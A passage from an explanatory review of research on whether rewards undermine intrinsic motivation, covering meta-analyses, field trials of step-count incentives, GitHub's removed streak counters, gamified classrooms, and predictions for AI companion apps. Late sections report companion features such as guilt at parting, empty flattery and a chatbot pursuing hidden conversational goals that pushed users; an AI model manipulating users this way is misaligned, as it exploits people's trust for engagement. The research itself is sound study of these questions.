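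Other differences are closer to errors. Cameron and Pierce counted some measurements taken while the reward was still on offer, when people might have been working for it. They discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with 4% in the new analysis. In one experiment with young children, they compared the rewarded group with children whose experimenter avoided eye contact and ignored their attempts to talk. Those children showed little interest in the activity afterwards, which made the reward look good by comparison. They also recorded another experiment's effect on self-reported interest as +2.80, when the correct figure was +0.22.

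The hardest disagreements to settle are about how to classify rewards. In one study, students could win up to two dollars depending on how quickly they assembled puzzles correctly. Cameron and Pierce treated this as a reward for finishing, while Deci and colleagues treated it as a reward for doing well. Both readings are reasonable, and enough choices like this can shift the average for a whole category.

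Rewards for doing well also varied between experiments. In most of them, everyone got the full reward, as if they had all excelled, and the effect was small (−0.15). In six experiments, some people got less than the maximum, and the effect was −0.88, the largest in the whole analysis. Deci and colleagues take this as a serious warning about performance pay, since most people outside the laboratory don't come top. But the comparison groups in those six experiments got no feedback, while people who got a smaller reward could tell from it that they had done badly. In three other experiments, the comparison group got the same bad news without a reward, and the difference almost vanished (−0.03). Much of the −0.88 may therefore come from the bad news, though there are too few studies to be sure.

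Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron replied to the 1999 analysis in the same journal. Ryan and colleagues write that its findings faced no significant challenges, but Ryan co-wrote the analysis, and the other side clearly didn't concede. In 2001 Cameron's side published a new meta-analysis, which this time separated dull tasks from interesting ones and again concluded that rewards are not generally harmful. It found that rewards increased free-choice motivation on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, praise helped, but expected tangible rewards did harm when they depended only loosely on how well people did. Rewards for reaching a particular level of performance did no harm and sometimes helped.

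By then the two sides agreed on more than their tone implied. Both found that praise usually helps, and that promising people a tangible reward just for doing an activity they like tends to make them do it less later. A companion app's reward for opening it each day looks closest to this kind. The two sides still disagreed about rewards for doing well, and about whether the harm is narrow enough for schools and employers to ignore.

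### The 2023 re-analysis

Lehtivuori (2023), in *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?*, repeated the exercise with 142 randomised laboratory experiments from 125 articles, following the method that Deci and colleagues had used. The results on the free-choice measure were very similar:

| Kind of reward | Free choice, Deci and colleagues | Free choice, Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
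| All rewards together | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Tangible, unexpected | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Tangible, not tied to the task | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| Tangible, for doing the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Tangible, for finishing it | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| Tangible, for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 |

Deci and colleagues' 1999 abstract gives −0.36 for rewards for finishing a task, but they got −0.44 when they left out one outlier. Neither analysis found a clear effect of rewards that people didn't expect or that didn't depend on the task. So a reward reduces interest only if people know about it beforehand and have to do the activity to get it.

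The two columns are not fully independent, because they draw on many of the same experiments. Lehtivuori also used only published articles, which would exaggerate the effects if journals prefer striking results, whereas Deci and colleagues had included unpublished dissertations. Promberger and Marteau point out that the older meta-analyses are also limited because almost all of their experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing.

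Children and college students seem to respond quite differently to rewards and praise. In the 2001 account, rewards for doing a task had an effect of −0.43 on children and −0.21 on college students. Praise had an effect of +0.11 on children, which was not clearly different from zero, and +0.43 on students. A single figure for "the undermining effect" therefore averages results from four-year-olds and undergraduates.

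Lehtivuori also combined 42 samples of employees and found no overall link between rewards and interest in the work. These studies measure the link as a correlation, *r*, from −1 to +1, where 0 means no link. The correlation was +0.19 for both base salary and positive feedback. For performance pay it was +0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, but the results varied greatly between studies. In studies where employees saw performance pay as more controlling than informative, the correlation was −0.10.

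It would be a mistake to treat this as a failed replication of the laboratory result. The studies only observed people, so employees who enjoy their work may simply earn more because they are good at it. And they asked about motivation in a job that still paid, whereas the laboratory experiments measured what people did after the pay had gone. For most employees the question of what they would do unpaid never comes up. (Trials outside the laboratory, covered next, come closer to testing it.)

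### Doing less without liking less

Many of the experiments also asked people how interesting or enjoyable they found the task, and their answers changed much less than their behaviour did. Deci and colleagues found effects on self-reported interest of −0.15 for rewards given for doing a task and −0.17 for rewards given for finishing it, less than half the effects on free choice. Rewards for doing well did not change reported interest. Lehtivuori found a clear fall in reported interest only with rewards for doing a task (−0.16), and even that depended on age.

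Behavior and self-reports differ most when people are rewarded for doing well. In Lehtivuori's analysis, these people spent less time on the task afterwards (−0.24) but said they liked it slightly more (+0.11). The more likely explanation seems to be that doing an activity and enjoying it are partly separate, much as wanting and liking are. A student who won five dollars for her pinball score may remember the game fondly and still not feel like playing for nothing. Another possible explanation is that questionnaires are crude, since a single rating from 1 to 7 picks up less than a stopwatch and people may politely say they enjoyed an experiment when they didn't. But a crude measure should shrink an effect, and it is harder to see why it would reverse one.

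Ryan and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Kou Murayama and others scanned people's brains while they played a stopwatch game. One group could win money for good timing, and the other got a similar sum afterwards as a surprise. Later, when neither group could win money, the first group played less in their free time, and their brains' reward areas responded less during the game. The weaker response could reflect a loss of either wanting or liking, and the scans don't show which.

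Even if the split between liking an activity and doing it is real, it is the opposite of the one critics of companion apps fear. People in the laboratory did less of an activity they still liked, whereas critics worry that users will keep using companions they have come to like less.

### Why the reward might do harm

According to the overjustification account, people who are rewarded conclude that they acted for the reward. This explains why surprise certificates didn't reduce children's motivation to draw, because a child can't conclude that she drew for a certificate she didn't know she would get. The account fits the toddlers less well, since 20-month-olds seem unlikely to reflect on their own reasons for picking up a clothes peg.

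The best support for cognitive evaluation theory comes from praise, because the same praise can feel like control or like evidence of competence. Deci and colleagues found five experiments that compared the two. Praise used to tell people how well they were doing raised free-choice motivation (*d* = +0.66), while praise used to press them to behave as the experimenter wanted lowered it (*d* = −0.44). Overjustification does not obviously explain this difference. But five experiments are not many, and cognitive evaluation theory can fit most results because nearly every tangible reward is both a bit controlling and a bit informative. Whether performance pay raised interest, lowered it or left it unchanged, the result could be explained by which of these aspects people had noticed more.

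Behaviourists explained behaviour by its consequences and made little use of inner needs. They expected a reward to add to whatever already kept a behaviour going, and its removal to return people to their starting level. A fall below that level was hard for them to explain, and several attributed it to flaws in the experiments. Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, was among the early critics of Deci's methods. Some of those criticisms still hold, since the samples were small, but a hundred later experiments make it hard to dismiss the drop as a mistake.

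The drop may also have less to do with motivation than either psychological theory implies. Goswami (2016), in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*, a doctoral thesis, lists several such possibilities:

- People may take the offer of money as a sign that the task is unpleasant.
- They may be disappointed when the money stops, as Deci's students could well have been when he told them it had run out.
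- If they know that the pay will end, they may do the work early, as shoppers stock up during a sale.
- They may have worked harder than usual for the money and want a rest.

The first of these is unlikely when people have already tried the task, and careful instructions can rule out the next two. The need for a rest is more interesting because it implies that the drop should be brief.

### A dip and a recovery

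Most experiments with adults measured free choice once, straight after the reward ended, so they couldn't distinguish a passing reaction from a lasting loss of interest. To see what happened next, Goswami recruited participants online and had them make 30 choices in a row between a maths problem and a funny television advert, each lasting up to 30 seconds. The problem was to find the two numbers in a grid of twelve that added up to 10. Most people chose the maths more than half the time without any pay. After eight choices, half of the participants learned that they could earn 5 cents for each correct answer over the next ten choices. Everyone then made twelve more choices without pay.

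In the first experiment, with 77 people, the paid group chose maths 88% of the time while the money was on offer, compared with 61% for the unpaid group. On the first choice after payment ended, the paid group's rate fell to 53%, while the unpaid group's was 72%, which looks like the classic undermining effect. But over the whole final round the two groups were nearly equal, at 66% and 65%.

Goswami then pooled ten experiments with 1,098 people and found the same dip and recovery. By the end, the paid group chose maths slightly more than before the pay began, relative to the unpaid group, though the gain was only just statistically significant. The paid group also rated the maths as a little more interesting (5.97 against 5.59, a *d* of about 0.16). Goswami and his adviser Oleg Urminsky published the work as *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017), where they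 argue that the dip comes from a wish for a break, not from lost interest.

They have two good pieces of evidence. In one experiment, some participants spent 90 seconds on an easy, unrelated activity after the pay ended, such as matching brand names to logos. This group no longer showed a dip, with 66% choosing maths on the next trial, compared with 63% of people who had never been paid. Others did the same activities but had to choose among topics or product categories, which a separate test had shown to be more tiring and to give people a greater sense of autonomy. Only 48% of them chose maths next, although making choices should have helped if the pay had damaged their sense of autonomy.

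The other experiment varied the pay. According to both overjustification and cognitive evaluation theory, a bigger reward should do more damage, since it is a more obvious reason for acting and a stronger form of control. The reverse happened:

| Pay per correct answer | Chose maths while the pay lasted | Chose maths on the first trial afterwards | Chose maths over the whole final round |
|---|---|---|---|
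| 1 cent | 70% | 45% | 52% |
| 5 cents | 89% | 45% | 60% |
| 50 cents | 89% | 63% | 74% |

People who never got paid chose maths 56% of the time on that first trial and 53% over the final round. The 5-cent and 50-cent groups had done the same amount of maths, so tiredness or practice can't easily explain why one dipped and the other didn't. Goswami suggests that well-paid people felt less need to make up for their effort, and that the task became more attractive through its association with a good reward. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result may be that the 50-cent group felt generously treated and wanted to give something back, since he had told them that earlier participants got only 5 cents.

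Some other evidence suggests that rewards can make a task more attractive, though researchers dispute this. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* describes experiments by Woolley and colleagues in which people who got a bonus right after a task became more interested in it than people who got the bonus later or not at all. If that finding holds up, the timing of a reward may matter as much as its size.

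Goswami shows fairly convincingly that a single measurement straight after a reward can't establish a lasting loss of interest in adults. But his final round lasted only about six minutes, which is a short time for judging whether interest has recovered. The maths was also hard work, unlike the adverts. Goswami and Urminsky report that the dip after a reward is smaller when the task is easier, so there might be no dip at all for activities people do to relax, which for many includes chatting with a companion.

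He also overstates how badly the older evidence fits. He writes that Deci and colleagues found no fall in how much people said they liked a task, but this is true only of rewards for doing the task well. Also, not every early experiment tested people within minutes of the reward. Deci's first paid students had at least a day's rest before he tested them again, and the nursery-school children had several days. When Deci and colleagues grouped the experiments with children by delay, tangible rewards reduced free choice by 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations in every group, and the effect was, if anything, largest after a week or more.

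Young children would not need a week's break from drawing, so the undermining effect in them looks real and reasonably lasting, at least with simple activities and expected rewards. For adults, the laboratory evidence is solid only for the short term. Tracking adults trial by trial, as Goswami did, but over several weeks and with an activity they do for pleasure, would show whether they recover or just take longer to lose interest.

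## Field trials of incentives and gamification

Field trials can show better than laboratory experiments whether a reward has lasting effects on adults, because in some trials researchers gave people points or money for months and kept measuring for months afterward.

When a payment stops, people usually do less than they did while it lasted. This is no sign of harm, since the money gave them a reason to act and that reason has gone. Showing an undermining effect takes a comparison with a control group that never had the reward:

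effect after withdrawal = rewarded group's average once the reward has stopped − control group's average over the same weeks

If the result is positive, some of the gain has lasted. If it is zero, people have gone back to normal, and if it is negative, the reward has left them doing less than before. A negative result is easy to confuse with a simple drop. In the BE FIT trial, for example, 200 adults tried to walk more, some of them as part of a family game. *Advancements and challenges in methodological approaches for game-based health interventions*, a review, reports that the players met their step goals less often once the game ended. That drop alone can't show whether they fell below the people who had never played.

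### Points and money for walking

Three larger or more recent trials by University of Pennsylvania researchers allow the right comparison. In all three, people wore a step-counting wristband, measured how much they normally walked over a short period, and then chose their own higher target.

The largest is BE ACTIVE, which its lead researcher describes in *Rigorous Testing of Behavior Change Interventions* (Fanaroff, 2024). It enrolled 1,062 adults with heart disease or a high risk of it. Their average age was 67, and they walked about 5,000 steps a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

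- 151 people in the control group got a daily text message with their step count and whether they had met their target.
- 304 people played a game. They started each week with 70 points and lost 10 for every day they missed their target. If they kept at least 40, they went up a level, on a ladder from blue to platinum, and otherwise they went down. A friend or relative got weekly reports on how they were doing.
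- 302 people started each week with $14 and lost $2 for every day they missed their target.
- 305 people got both the game and the money.

The rewards lasted for 12 months. For the next six, everyone got only the text messages.

*Effectiveness of Behaviorally Designed Gamification Interventions With Social Incentives* (2019) covers STEP UP, a trial with 602 overweight adults whose average age was 39. They worked for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to Chen, Changolkar and colleagues (2020), in *Association between behavioral phenotypes and response to a physical activity intervention*. Three groups of about 150 played similar games for 24 weeks. One group had support from someone they knew, one collaborated in teams, and one competed against other players. A control group of 151 had only a step-counting wristband. The researchers then ended the game and counted steps for another 12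 weeks.

A third, smaller trial, *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* (Agarwal, Waddell and colleagues, 2021), assigned 180 overweight veterans to three groups of 60. One group played the game with a supporter. Another did the same and also had a $120 account, which lost $10 for each week they missed their goal. The control group had only the wristband. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and follow-up lasted eight.

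The table shows how many more steps a day each group gained than the control group in the same trial.

| Trial | Group | Extra steps during treatment | Extra steps after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BE ACTIVE | Game | +538 | +460 |
| BE ACTIVE | Money | +492 | +328 |
| BE ACTIVE | Game and money | +868 | +576 |
| STEP UP | Game with competition | +920 | +569 |
| STEP UP | Game with support | +689 | +428 |
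| STEP UP | Game with collaboration | +637 | +126 |
| Veterans | Game | +433 | −160 |
| Veterans | Game and money | +1,224 | +564 |

Every group lost some of its gain, but only one of the eight, the game-only group of veterans, fell below its control group. That result is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −983 to +663 steps). During follow-up, these veterans met their target on 32% of days, compared with 26% for the control group, which doesn't look much like lost interest.

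The official conclusions are less favorable, but they depend on strict statistical thresholds. In BE ACTIVE only the group with both rewards stayed clearly above the control group, in STEP UP only the competition group did, and among the veterans neither group did. Because BE ACTIVE compared three groups with the control group, its threshold for the *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the reward had no effect) was about 0.017 instead of the usual 0.05. The game-only group's *p*-value was 0.0171, just above the threshold. By the trial's own rules, it is correct that only the combined rewards had a lasting effect, but this conclusion makes the game look much less successful than it was.

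### Could the trials have missed a loss?

To judge whether a reward did harm, it is more useful to estimate how far below the control group the rewarded group could plausibly be than to test whether the gain lasted, which doesn't measure harm directly.

The most relevant laboratory effect, for rewards given just for doing an activity, was a *d* of about −0.4. To convert that into steps, one needs the standard deviation, which can be estimated from the width of a confidence interval and the sizes of the two groups:

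standard deviation ≈ (half the interval's width ÷ 1.96) ÷ √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

According to the American College of Cardiology's trial summary, *BE ACTIVE*, the 95% confidence interval for the game group after the game ended was 82 to 838 steps above the control group. The interval's half-width of 378 steps and the group sizes of 304 and 151 imply a standard deviation of about 1,900 steps. An effect as large as the laboratory one would therefore have put the players roughly 770 steps below the control group, far outside the interval. For people who got only money, the interval extended to 50 steps below the control group.

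The collaboration group, which had the weakest result in STEP UP, could plausibly have finished up to 248 steps below its control group, but a laboratory-sized effect would be a drop of more than 600. The veterans' trial is too small to exclude such an effect, because by the same calculation *d* = −0.4 would be a drop of about 920 steps there, just inside the interval for the game-only group.

In the two larger trials, then, rewards for walking did not leave people nearly as badly off as laboratory experiments would suggest. But the trials show only the net effect. After a year of walking more, people may be fitter, have new habits and know how far they walk on an ordinary day, and these benefits could hide some loss of interest in walking itself. Someone who only wants to be healthier probably wouldn't mind that loss, but because the trials can't rule it out, they are better evidence about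 behaviour than about intrinsic motivation.

Missing data also make the lasting gains somewhat less certain. By the last month of BE ACTIVE, only about 70% of days had a usable step count, and the researchers estimated the rest. If people who had lost interest in walking also stopped wearing the wristband, and did so more often in the rewarded groups, the results would overstate those gains.

When rewards are offered for a shorter time, less of the gain seems to last. *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults* tested larger rewards on an online platform that normally pays its users 10 cents for 10,000 steps. For two weeks, some users could earn $2 instead. Any effect had disappeared within two weeks of the $2 offer ending. People may need months of practice for a gain to last, but this experiment differs from the others in too many ways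 to be sure. Its users also kept earning at least their usual 10 cents throughout.

### Why walking is a lenient test

Rewards can't undermine an interest that people never had, and many people in these trials weren't fond of exercise. BE ACTIVE accepted only people who walked fewer than 7,500 steps a day. *What motivates participants* (2025) reports interviews with 55 of them, 30 whose step counts had changed most favourably and 25 who had done poorly. Those who had done poorly were more likely to dislike exercise, and one of them hated even thinking about it. The published step counts don't separate people who enjoyed walking from people who didn't, so gains among everyone else could hide a loss among the keenest walkers.

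The rewards were also rather weak. Interviewees said $2 a day was too little to motivate them, and a few players didn't know they had been in a game. Interviewees valued having a target, seeing their step count and feeling accountable to someone. One successful participant said the real incentive was "that somebody was watching me".

That remark fits poorly with cognitive evaluation theory, according to which surveillance undermines interest. But the trial can't settle the matter, because everyone was watched, including the control group, and the text messages continued after the rewards stopped. The follow-up was therefore unlike a free-choice period, in which people think nobody is watching.

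The control group, which received no points or money, averaged 1,418 more steps a day during the first year than at the start, more than twice the additional gain from the game. Some of that increase may be due to the texts and the wristband. Some is probably regression to the mean, since people who qualified because of an unusually quiet week would have walked more anyway. BE ACTIVE had no group without text messages, so it can't separate the two effects.

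Finally, the people in these trials wanted to walk more. Agarwal and colleagues wrote to 10,046 veterans, and fewer than 2% joined. Everyone chose their own target. Their motivation was therefore probably mostly autonomous, and points for meeting their own targets may feel more like help than pressure. By contrast, a company that rewards users for opening its app has chosen the target for them.

### GitHub's missing streaks

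Streak counters are closer to the daily rewards in companion apps, because they give people credit just for turning up. Every profile on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, used to show two of them, one for the developer's current run of consecutive days with a contribution and one for their longest run. GitHub removed both without warning on 19 May 2016.

This created a natural experiment, a change that researchers don't control but can study much as if they had arranged it. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 developers and compared it before and after the change.

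Long streaks became much rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those started in early 2016 passed 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those started in early 2017. Most developers never kept long streaks. In the weeks both before and after the counters were removed, the average streak that began on a Monday lasted about 2.3 days, and well under 1% lasted more than a week. The counters seem to have mattered a lot to a small minority. Surprisingly, developers whose streaks had already passed 200 days showed no immediate reaction to the removal.

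Developers also did slightly less of their work at weekends. The share of contributions made on a Saturday or Sunday fell from 21.88% in the year before the change to 21.79% in the year after. Among developers with a streak of at least 20 days, it fell from 24.33% to 23.99%. Moldon and colleagues also estimated the immediate effect from the weeks around 19 May and got much larger falls, of nearly 10 percentage points using one week on each side and 2.4 using three. Because the estimates vary so much with the number of weeks included, their size is not convincing. The direction is fairly convincing, since they found no comparable fall when they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in an earlier week of 2016.

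In streaks of 60 days or more, developers made exactly one contribution, the minimum needed to keep a streak alive, on 36% of days before the change and 32% after it. Towards the end of these streaks, the share was over 40% before and roughly 36% after. Some developers had evidently been logging in to make one small contribution so that their streak wouldn't reset. A companion app's daily reward could produce the same kind of visit, and each one would count towards retention.

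These results show that the counters influenced what people did, but not that anyone lost interest in programming. A developer who used to correct a spelling mistake every Sunday to protect her streak might now spend Sundays with her family. Her activity has fallen because she has lost one reason to be active, just as it would if someone had stopped paying her, but she may like programming as much as ever. To find an undermining effect, researchers would have to show that she now programs less than if she had never seen a counter, and they had no such comparison because GitHub had shown the counters to everyone. Moldon and colleagues point out that a better experiment would have observed the introduction of the counters as well as their removal.

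There is also no sign of a general decline in contributions. Total weekend contributions rose from 45.3 million in the year before the change to 48.6 million in the year after, even as their share fell. The site's growth may explain the rise, so it isn't evidence that interest held up. The logs can't be used to tell whether people enjoyed contributing.

Some developers had good reasons to want a counter. Moldon and colleagues found about 1,600 who had signed up to a public challenge, such as writing code every day for 100 days. Many gave up as soon as the counters disappeared. Others still reached 100 days, and a good number of those stopped before day 105, presumably because they had been following the challenge rather than the counter. A counter can help someone learning to program keep to her own plan, but it makes it harder for someone who wants Sundays off to take them.

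### When a streak breaks

The GitHub data also contain a rough test of how losing a streak affects people. While the counters were still in place, public holidays and GitHub server failures ended many streaks at once. The share of developers with a streak of at least 20 days dropped suddenly, then returned to about its old level about 20 days later. For longer streaks, the share took correspondingly longer to recover.

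One would expect that pattern if most people whose streaks had broken started new ones almost immediately. If losing a streak had put many of them off, the share would have stayed down. Moldon and colleagues read the recovery as a sign that streaks have a natural base rate, which would make the counter less important than it seems. But after the counters disappeared, the share fell more gradually and didn't fully recover.

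These are population averages, however, so a few people could have quit in disgust without it showing. The reason a streak ended may also matter. A developer whose streak ends because a server fails has no reason to blame herself. Someone who forgets to open XingYe and loses progress with a character might well take it harder, as Ge and Hu suspect, but the GitHub data can't confirm that.

### Gamified classrooms

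Schools and universities have tested gamification far more often than anyone else, typically by adding points, badges and leaderboards to an ordinary course. On average, students say that they like it. One meta-analysis combined 35 classroom interventions with 2,500 students and found that gamification raised intrinsic motivation by *g* = 0.257, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.471. (Hedges' *g* is *d* with a correction for small samples, and can be read in the same way.)

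It also looked at the three needs of self-determination theory, with surprising results:

| Need | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.638 | 0.139 to 1.136 | 11 |
| Relatedness | 1.776 | 0.737 to 2.814 | 4 |
| Competence | 0.277 | 0.001 to 0.553 | 12 |

The results for points and badges are nearly the reverse of what one would expect, which is that they would help most with competence, because they give students feedback on how well they are doing, and threaten autonomy, because teachers use them to get students to do what the teacher wants.

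The most likely reason is that a gamified course contains more than points. Teachers who gamify a course often let students choose between assignments or work in teams, and either change could raise motivation on its own. Because these changes may explain the improvement in autonomy, it is poor evidence that points protect autonomy. Several of the studies reported that leaderboards made students near the bottom feel incompetent. The very large figure for relatedness comes from only four interventions and probably reflects group work more than games.

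A newer analysis of younger students, *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* (2025), is even more positive. It combined 41 results from primary and secondary schools and found an overall effect on motivation of *g* = 0.654 (0.638 for intrinsic motivation and 0.713 for extrinsic). The paper describes the effect on extrinsic motivation as greater, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Primary school children gained much less (0.309) than students in secondary school (1.015) or high school (0.821), which is consistent with the laboratory finding that rewards do more harm to children than to college students.

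Both averages conceal very different results. A statistic called *I*² estimates how much of the variation between results is more than chance, and it is about 84% in the first analysis and 89% in the second. Combined with the number of results, *k*, and the standard error of the average, *SE*, it gives a rough idea of how widely the true effects are spread:

spread of true effects ≈ √(*I*² × *k* × *SE*²)

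This comes to about 0.59 for the first analysis and 0.65 for the second. If the true effects follow a bell curve, gamification would lower intrinsic motivation in about a third of interventions like those in the first analysis, and motivation in general in about a sixth of interventions like those in the second. These figures are approximate, but they suggest that the failures are not just due to chance.

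In the best-known negative result, Hanus and Fox (2015) followed students over time and found that a gamified course lowered their intrinsic motivation. Later reviewers have blamed competition, poor design, fading novelty, and mandatory participation. Mandatory participation is the explanation that best fits cognitive evaluation theory, since the same badge may seem like an extra to a volunteer but a demand to someone who can't refuse it.

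In another experiment, Mekler and colleagues (2017) found that points and similar features got people to produce more without changing their intrinsic motivation. An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Gamification Absolved?* (2014), a commentary on that earlier experiment, accepts that points, levels and leaderboards don't undermine motivation "as such", but it adds that undermining appears weaker when measured by what people say about their interest than by what they freely choose to do.

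This is a serious problem for the classroom evidence. Of the 31 articles examined in the first meta-analysis, 29 used questionnaires, some used interviews, and none recorded whether students continued with the subject when they didn't have to. A questionnaire given at the end of a gamified course wouldn't show that a student who still says she likes the subject now does less of it. The step counts and GitHub logs record what people did, but not whether they enjoyed it.

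### Novelty and weak comparisons

The length of a gamified course seems to matter a good deal. In the meta-analysis of 35 interventions, those lasting one to three months had an average effect of 0.610, while the average for those lasting more than a semester was slightly below zero. Students may enjoy a leaderboard because it is new and tire of it by the second term. But the meta-analysis compared different courses, and long courses may differ from short ones in other ways. To show that novelty wears off, researchers would need to measure the same students repeatedly, preferably including once after the points were removed.

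The effect also varied with who taught the classes. It was 0.613 when one instructor taught both the gamified class and the ordinary one, and −0.143 when different instructors taught them. Both figures are hard to trust. If there are two instructors, one may be better, while a single instructor knows which class is getting the new method, may have designed it herself, and will probably be more enthusiastic about it.

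The average effect of gamification can depend heavily on weak studies. *Gamification on Mathematics Engagement and Motivation in Secondary School and Higher Education* (Ratinho, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies of mathematics courses, most of which reported that gamification had helped. But 30 had no control group, and another four lacked the figures needed for the average. The remaining 11 gave an average effect on motivation of 0.383. Leaving out the studies with lower quality scores reduced that average to 0.107, with an interval from −0.368 to 0.581.

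The estimate dropped by almost three quarters. It is still consistent with their main result, as they note, because the intervals overlap, but it is also compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no effect, or a loss about as large as the laboratory one. They also found no clear link between a study's quality score and its result, so the drop might be partly chance, but there are too few good studies to tell.

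Only four of the 45 studies found that gamification did harm, but they help show who is at risk. In one, competitive features reduced the motivation of students who had been motivated at the start. In another, where students could win cinema tickets or marks towards their grade, one measure of motivation was more than 1.5 standard deviations lower in the gamified group. Ratinho and colleagues suggest that badges and leaderboards may suit students who need an outside push but feel controlling to those who already like the subject. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a handful of studies with different games and questionnaires, but it agrees with the laboratory results for enjoyable and dull tasks.

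## What reward research predicts for companions

Taken literally, the undermining effect predicts that users will depend less on a companion app, not more, once its rewards stop. If an app gives a woman affection points for chatting and later drops them, she should chat less than if she had never received any.

In practice, an app may never drop its rewards, so a user could lose all interest in talking to the companion and still open the app every day for the points. Her record of daily visits wouldn't show the change.

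Much of engagement optimisation doesn't involve a reward of this kind. Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*, distinguish extrinsic rewards, which are incentives outside an activity, from intrinsic ones, which are the good feelings the activity itself produces. Affection points are extrinsic, but a funny or tender reply is part of the conversation. When Chai's software picked the most engaging of four drafts, it made the conversation more absorbing without offering anything extra for taking part, so the undermining effect gives no reason to think that users would lose interest.

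Rewards that share a brain system can still affect motivation differently. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the brain's reward system reacts in similar ways to material rewards and to being liked or understood. In the laboratory, however, praise raised free-choice motivation while expected payments lowered it.

### Six features

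The table compares six common companion features against the three conditions under which laboratory research found that rewards reduce interest in an activity: people expect the reward, have to do the activity to get it, and find it controlling. The last column gives the effect that cognitive evaluation theory predicts. The column on whether each feature feels controlling is guesswork based on the feature's design.

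| Feature | Do users expect it? | Does it depend on use? | How it probably feels | Predicted effect on interest in chatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Often, once they know the character | Loosely, since almost any message can earn it | Informative if specific, controlling if it presses for more | Up if informative, down if controlling |
| Points and levels | Yes | Yes, on how much they chat | Mostly controlling, because they track repetition more than skill | Down |
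| Streaks and daily rewards | Yes | Yes, on opening the app | Controlling | Down |
| Paid affection | Yes | More on payment than on use | Controlling if the character is colder to people who don't pay | Unclear |
| Guilt at parting | After the first few times | It follows an attempt to leave | Controlling | Down, even if sessions get longer |
| Memory of the user | Usually | It builds up with use, but no single visit earns it | More like attention than pressure | None, or up |

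Streaks and daily rewards are the clearest case, because they meet all three conditions.

Praise is harder to classify. A user learns something about her writing if a companion tells her that the third line of her poem is the best one, but not if it admires every message she sends. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, apply self-determination theory to technology and suggest checking whether a device's feedback gives people a feeling of mastery or comes across as empty praise. Constant flattery may do other harm, but the theory gives little reason to expect it to make people want to chat less.

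Paid affection differs from the classic experiments because the user spends money rather than receiving it. A man who pays for a warmer character can hardly conclude that he talks to her for the money, and if anything he may conclude that he likes her a lot.

Memory may do more than any of the other features to keep people using a companion. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that a system that accumulates knowledge of one person can come to seem irreplaceable. A user who leaves then loses a shared history as well as a product. That history is a reason to stay, but cognitive evaluation theory barely covers it because nobody is offering it as a reward.

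It's easy to misjudge how a feature will feel to users, and even curiosity about them can feel like pressure. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults spent a month talking to a companion called Day, without knowing that it had a goal for each conversation. Some felt "pushed" when Day kept asking for more about how something had made them feel. When the researchers later revealed the goals and strategies, some participants found this empowering, while others were disenchanted. So people can differ in whether they still endorse a conversation once they know how it worked, which was the open question about the man who stayed up until midnight. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how common either reaction is.

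Researchers can fit the theory to almost any result once they have seen it, so to test the table's predictions fairly, they would have to ask users how a feature feels before measuring what they do.

### What else has to be true

Even if every row of the table is right, the worst outcome in the last column is that a user gets bored with the chatbot, so predicting harm to users requires at least one further premise.

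The simplest risk is displacement. Citing research on video games and other media, Peters and colleagues warn that too much engagement can crowd out healthy activities. They explain that this can happen even to someone who enjoys using a product, because it can satisfy a person's needs at one level, such as the interface, while frustrating them at another, such as life as a whole. They call such products addictive.

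However, the best evidence from gaming doesn't support displacement. Weinstein, Przybylski and Murayama (2017), in *A prospective study of the motivational and health dynamics*, surveyed 2,316 American adults who played games online, then surveyed them again six months later. People with more symptoms of disordered gaming at the start did not later spend less time with friends and family or get less exercise. The study measured each of these with a single question, didn't measure sleep or work, and included few people with serious problems. Still, if gaming usually displaced a social life, some sign of it should have appeared in a sample of this size.

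Another premise is that companions satisfy the need for relatedness too easily. They are always available and nearly always kind, while a friend may be busy or in a bad mood. *A cross-sectional study on gaming intensity and social vulnerability in adolescents* describes a similar argument about games, the need-density hypothesis, which holds that games are riskiest for people whose needs are met much more inside the game than outside it. Games satisfy these needs immediately and consistently, and companions arguably do so even more.

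Some findings fit this prediction. *Basic psychological needs in gambling and gaming problems* cites studies in which people with worse gaming problems tended to have their needs frustrated in daily life and satisfied in the game. In the survey by Weinstein and colleagues, lower need satisfaction predicted more symptoms six months later, and more symptoms predicted lower need satisfaction. Both links were weak. A difference of one standard deviation in need satisfaction predicted a difference of 0.08 standard deviations in later symptoms, and the reverse link was 0.06.

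These findings conflict with Peters and colleagues' claim that designers can always safely target the three needs because nobody can feel too competent or too connected. The claim may be true of a person's life as a whole, but satisfaction inside one product can evidently accompany trouble outside it, as their own distinction between levels would suggest.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on companions, from a survey of 666 users in China. The more a companion satisfied people's needs, the more dependent on it they were (a standardised link of 0.32, after allowing for how human it seemed). The link was stronger among lonelier people in the full sample, but not clearly so among the 583 who mainly used one of five named companion apps. Part of the main result may come from overlap between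 the questions, because one item in the dependence scale is about whether the companion really understands the user, and the need-satisfaction scale has similar items about feeling accepted and connected.

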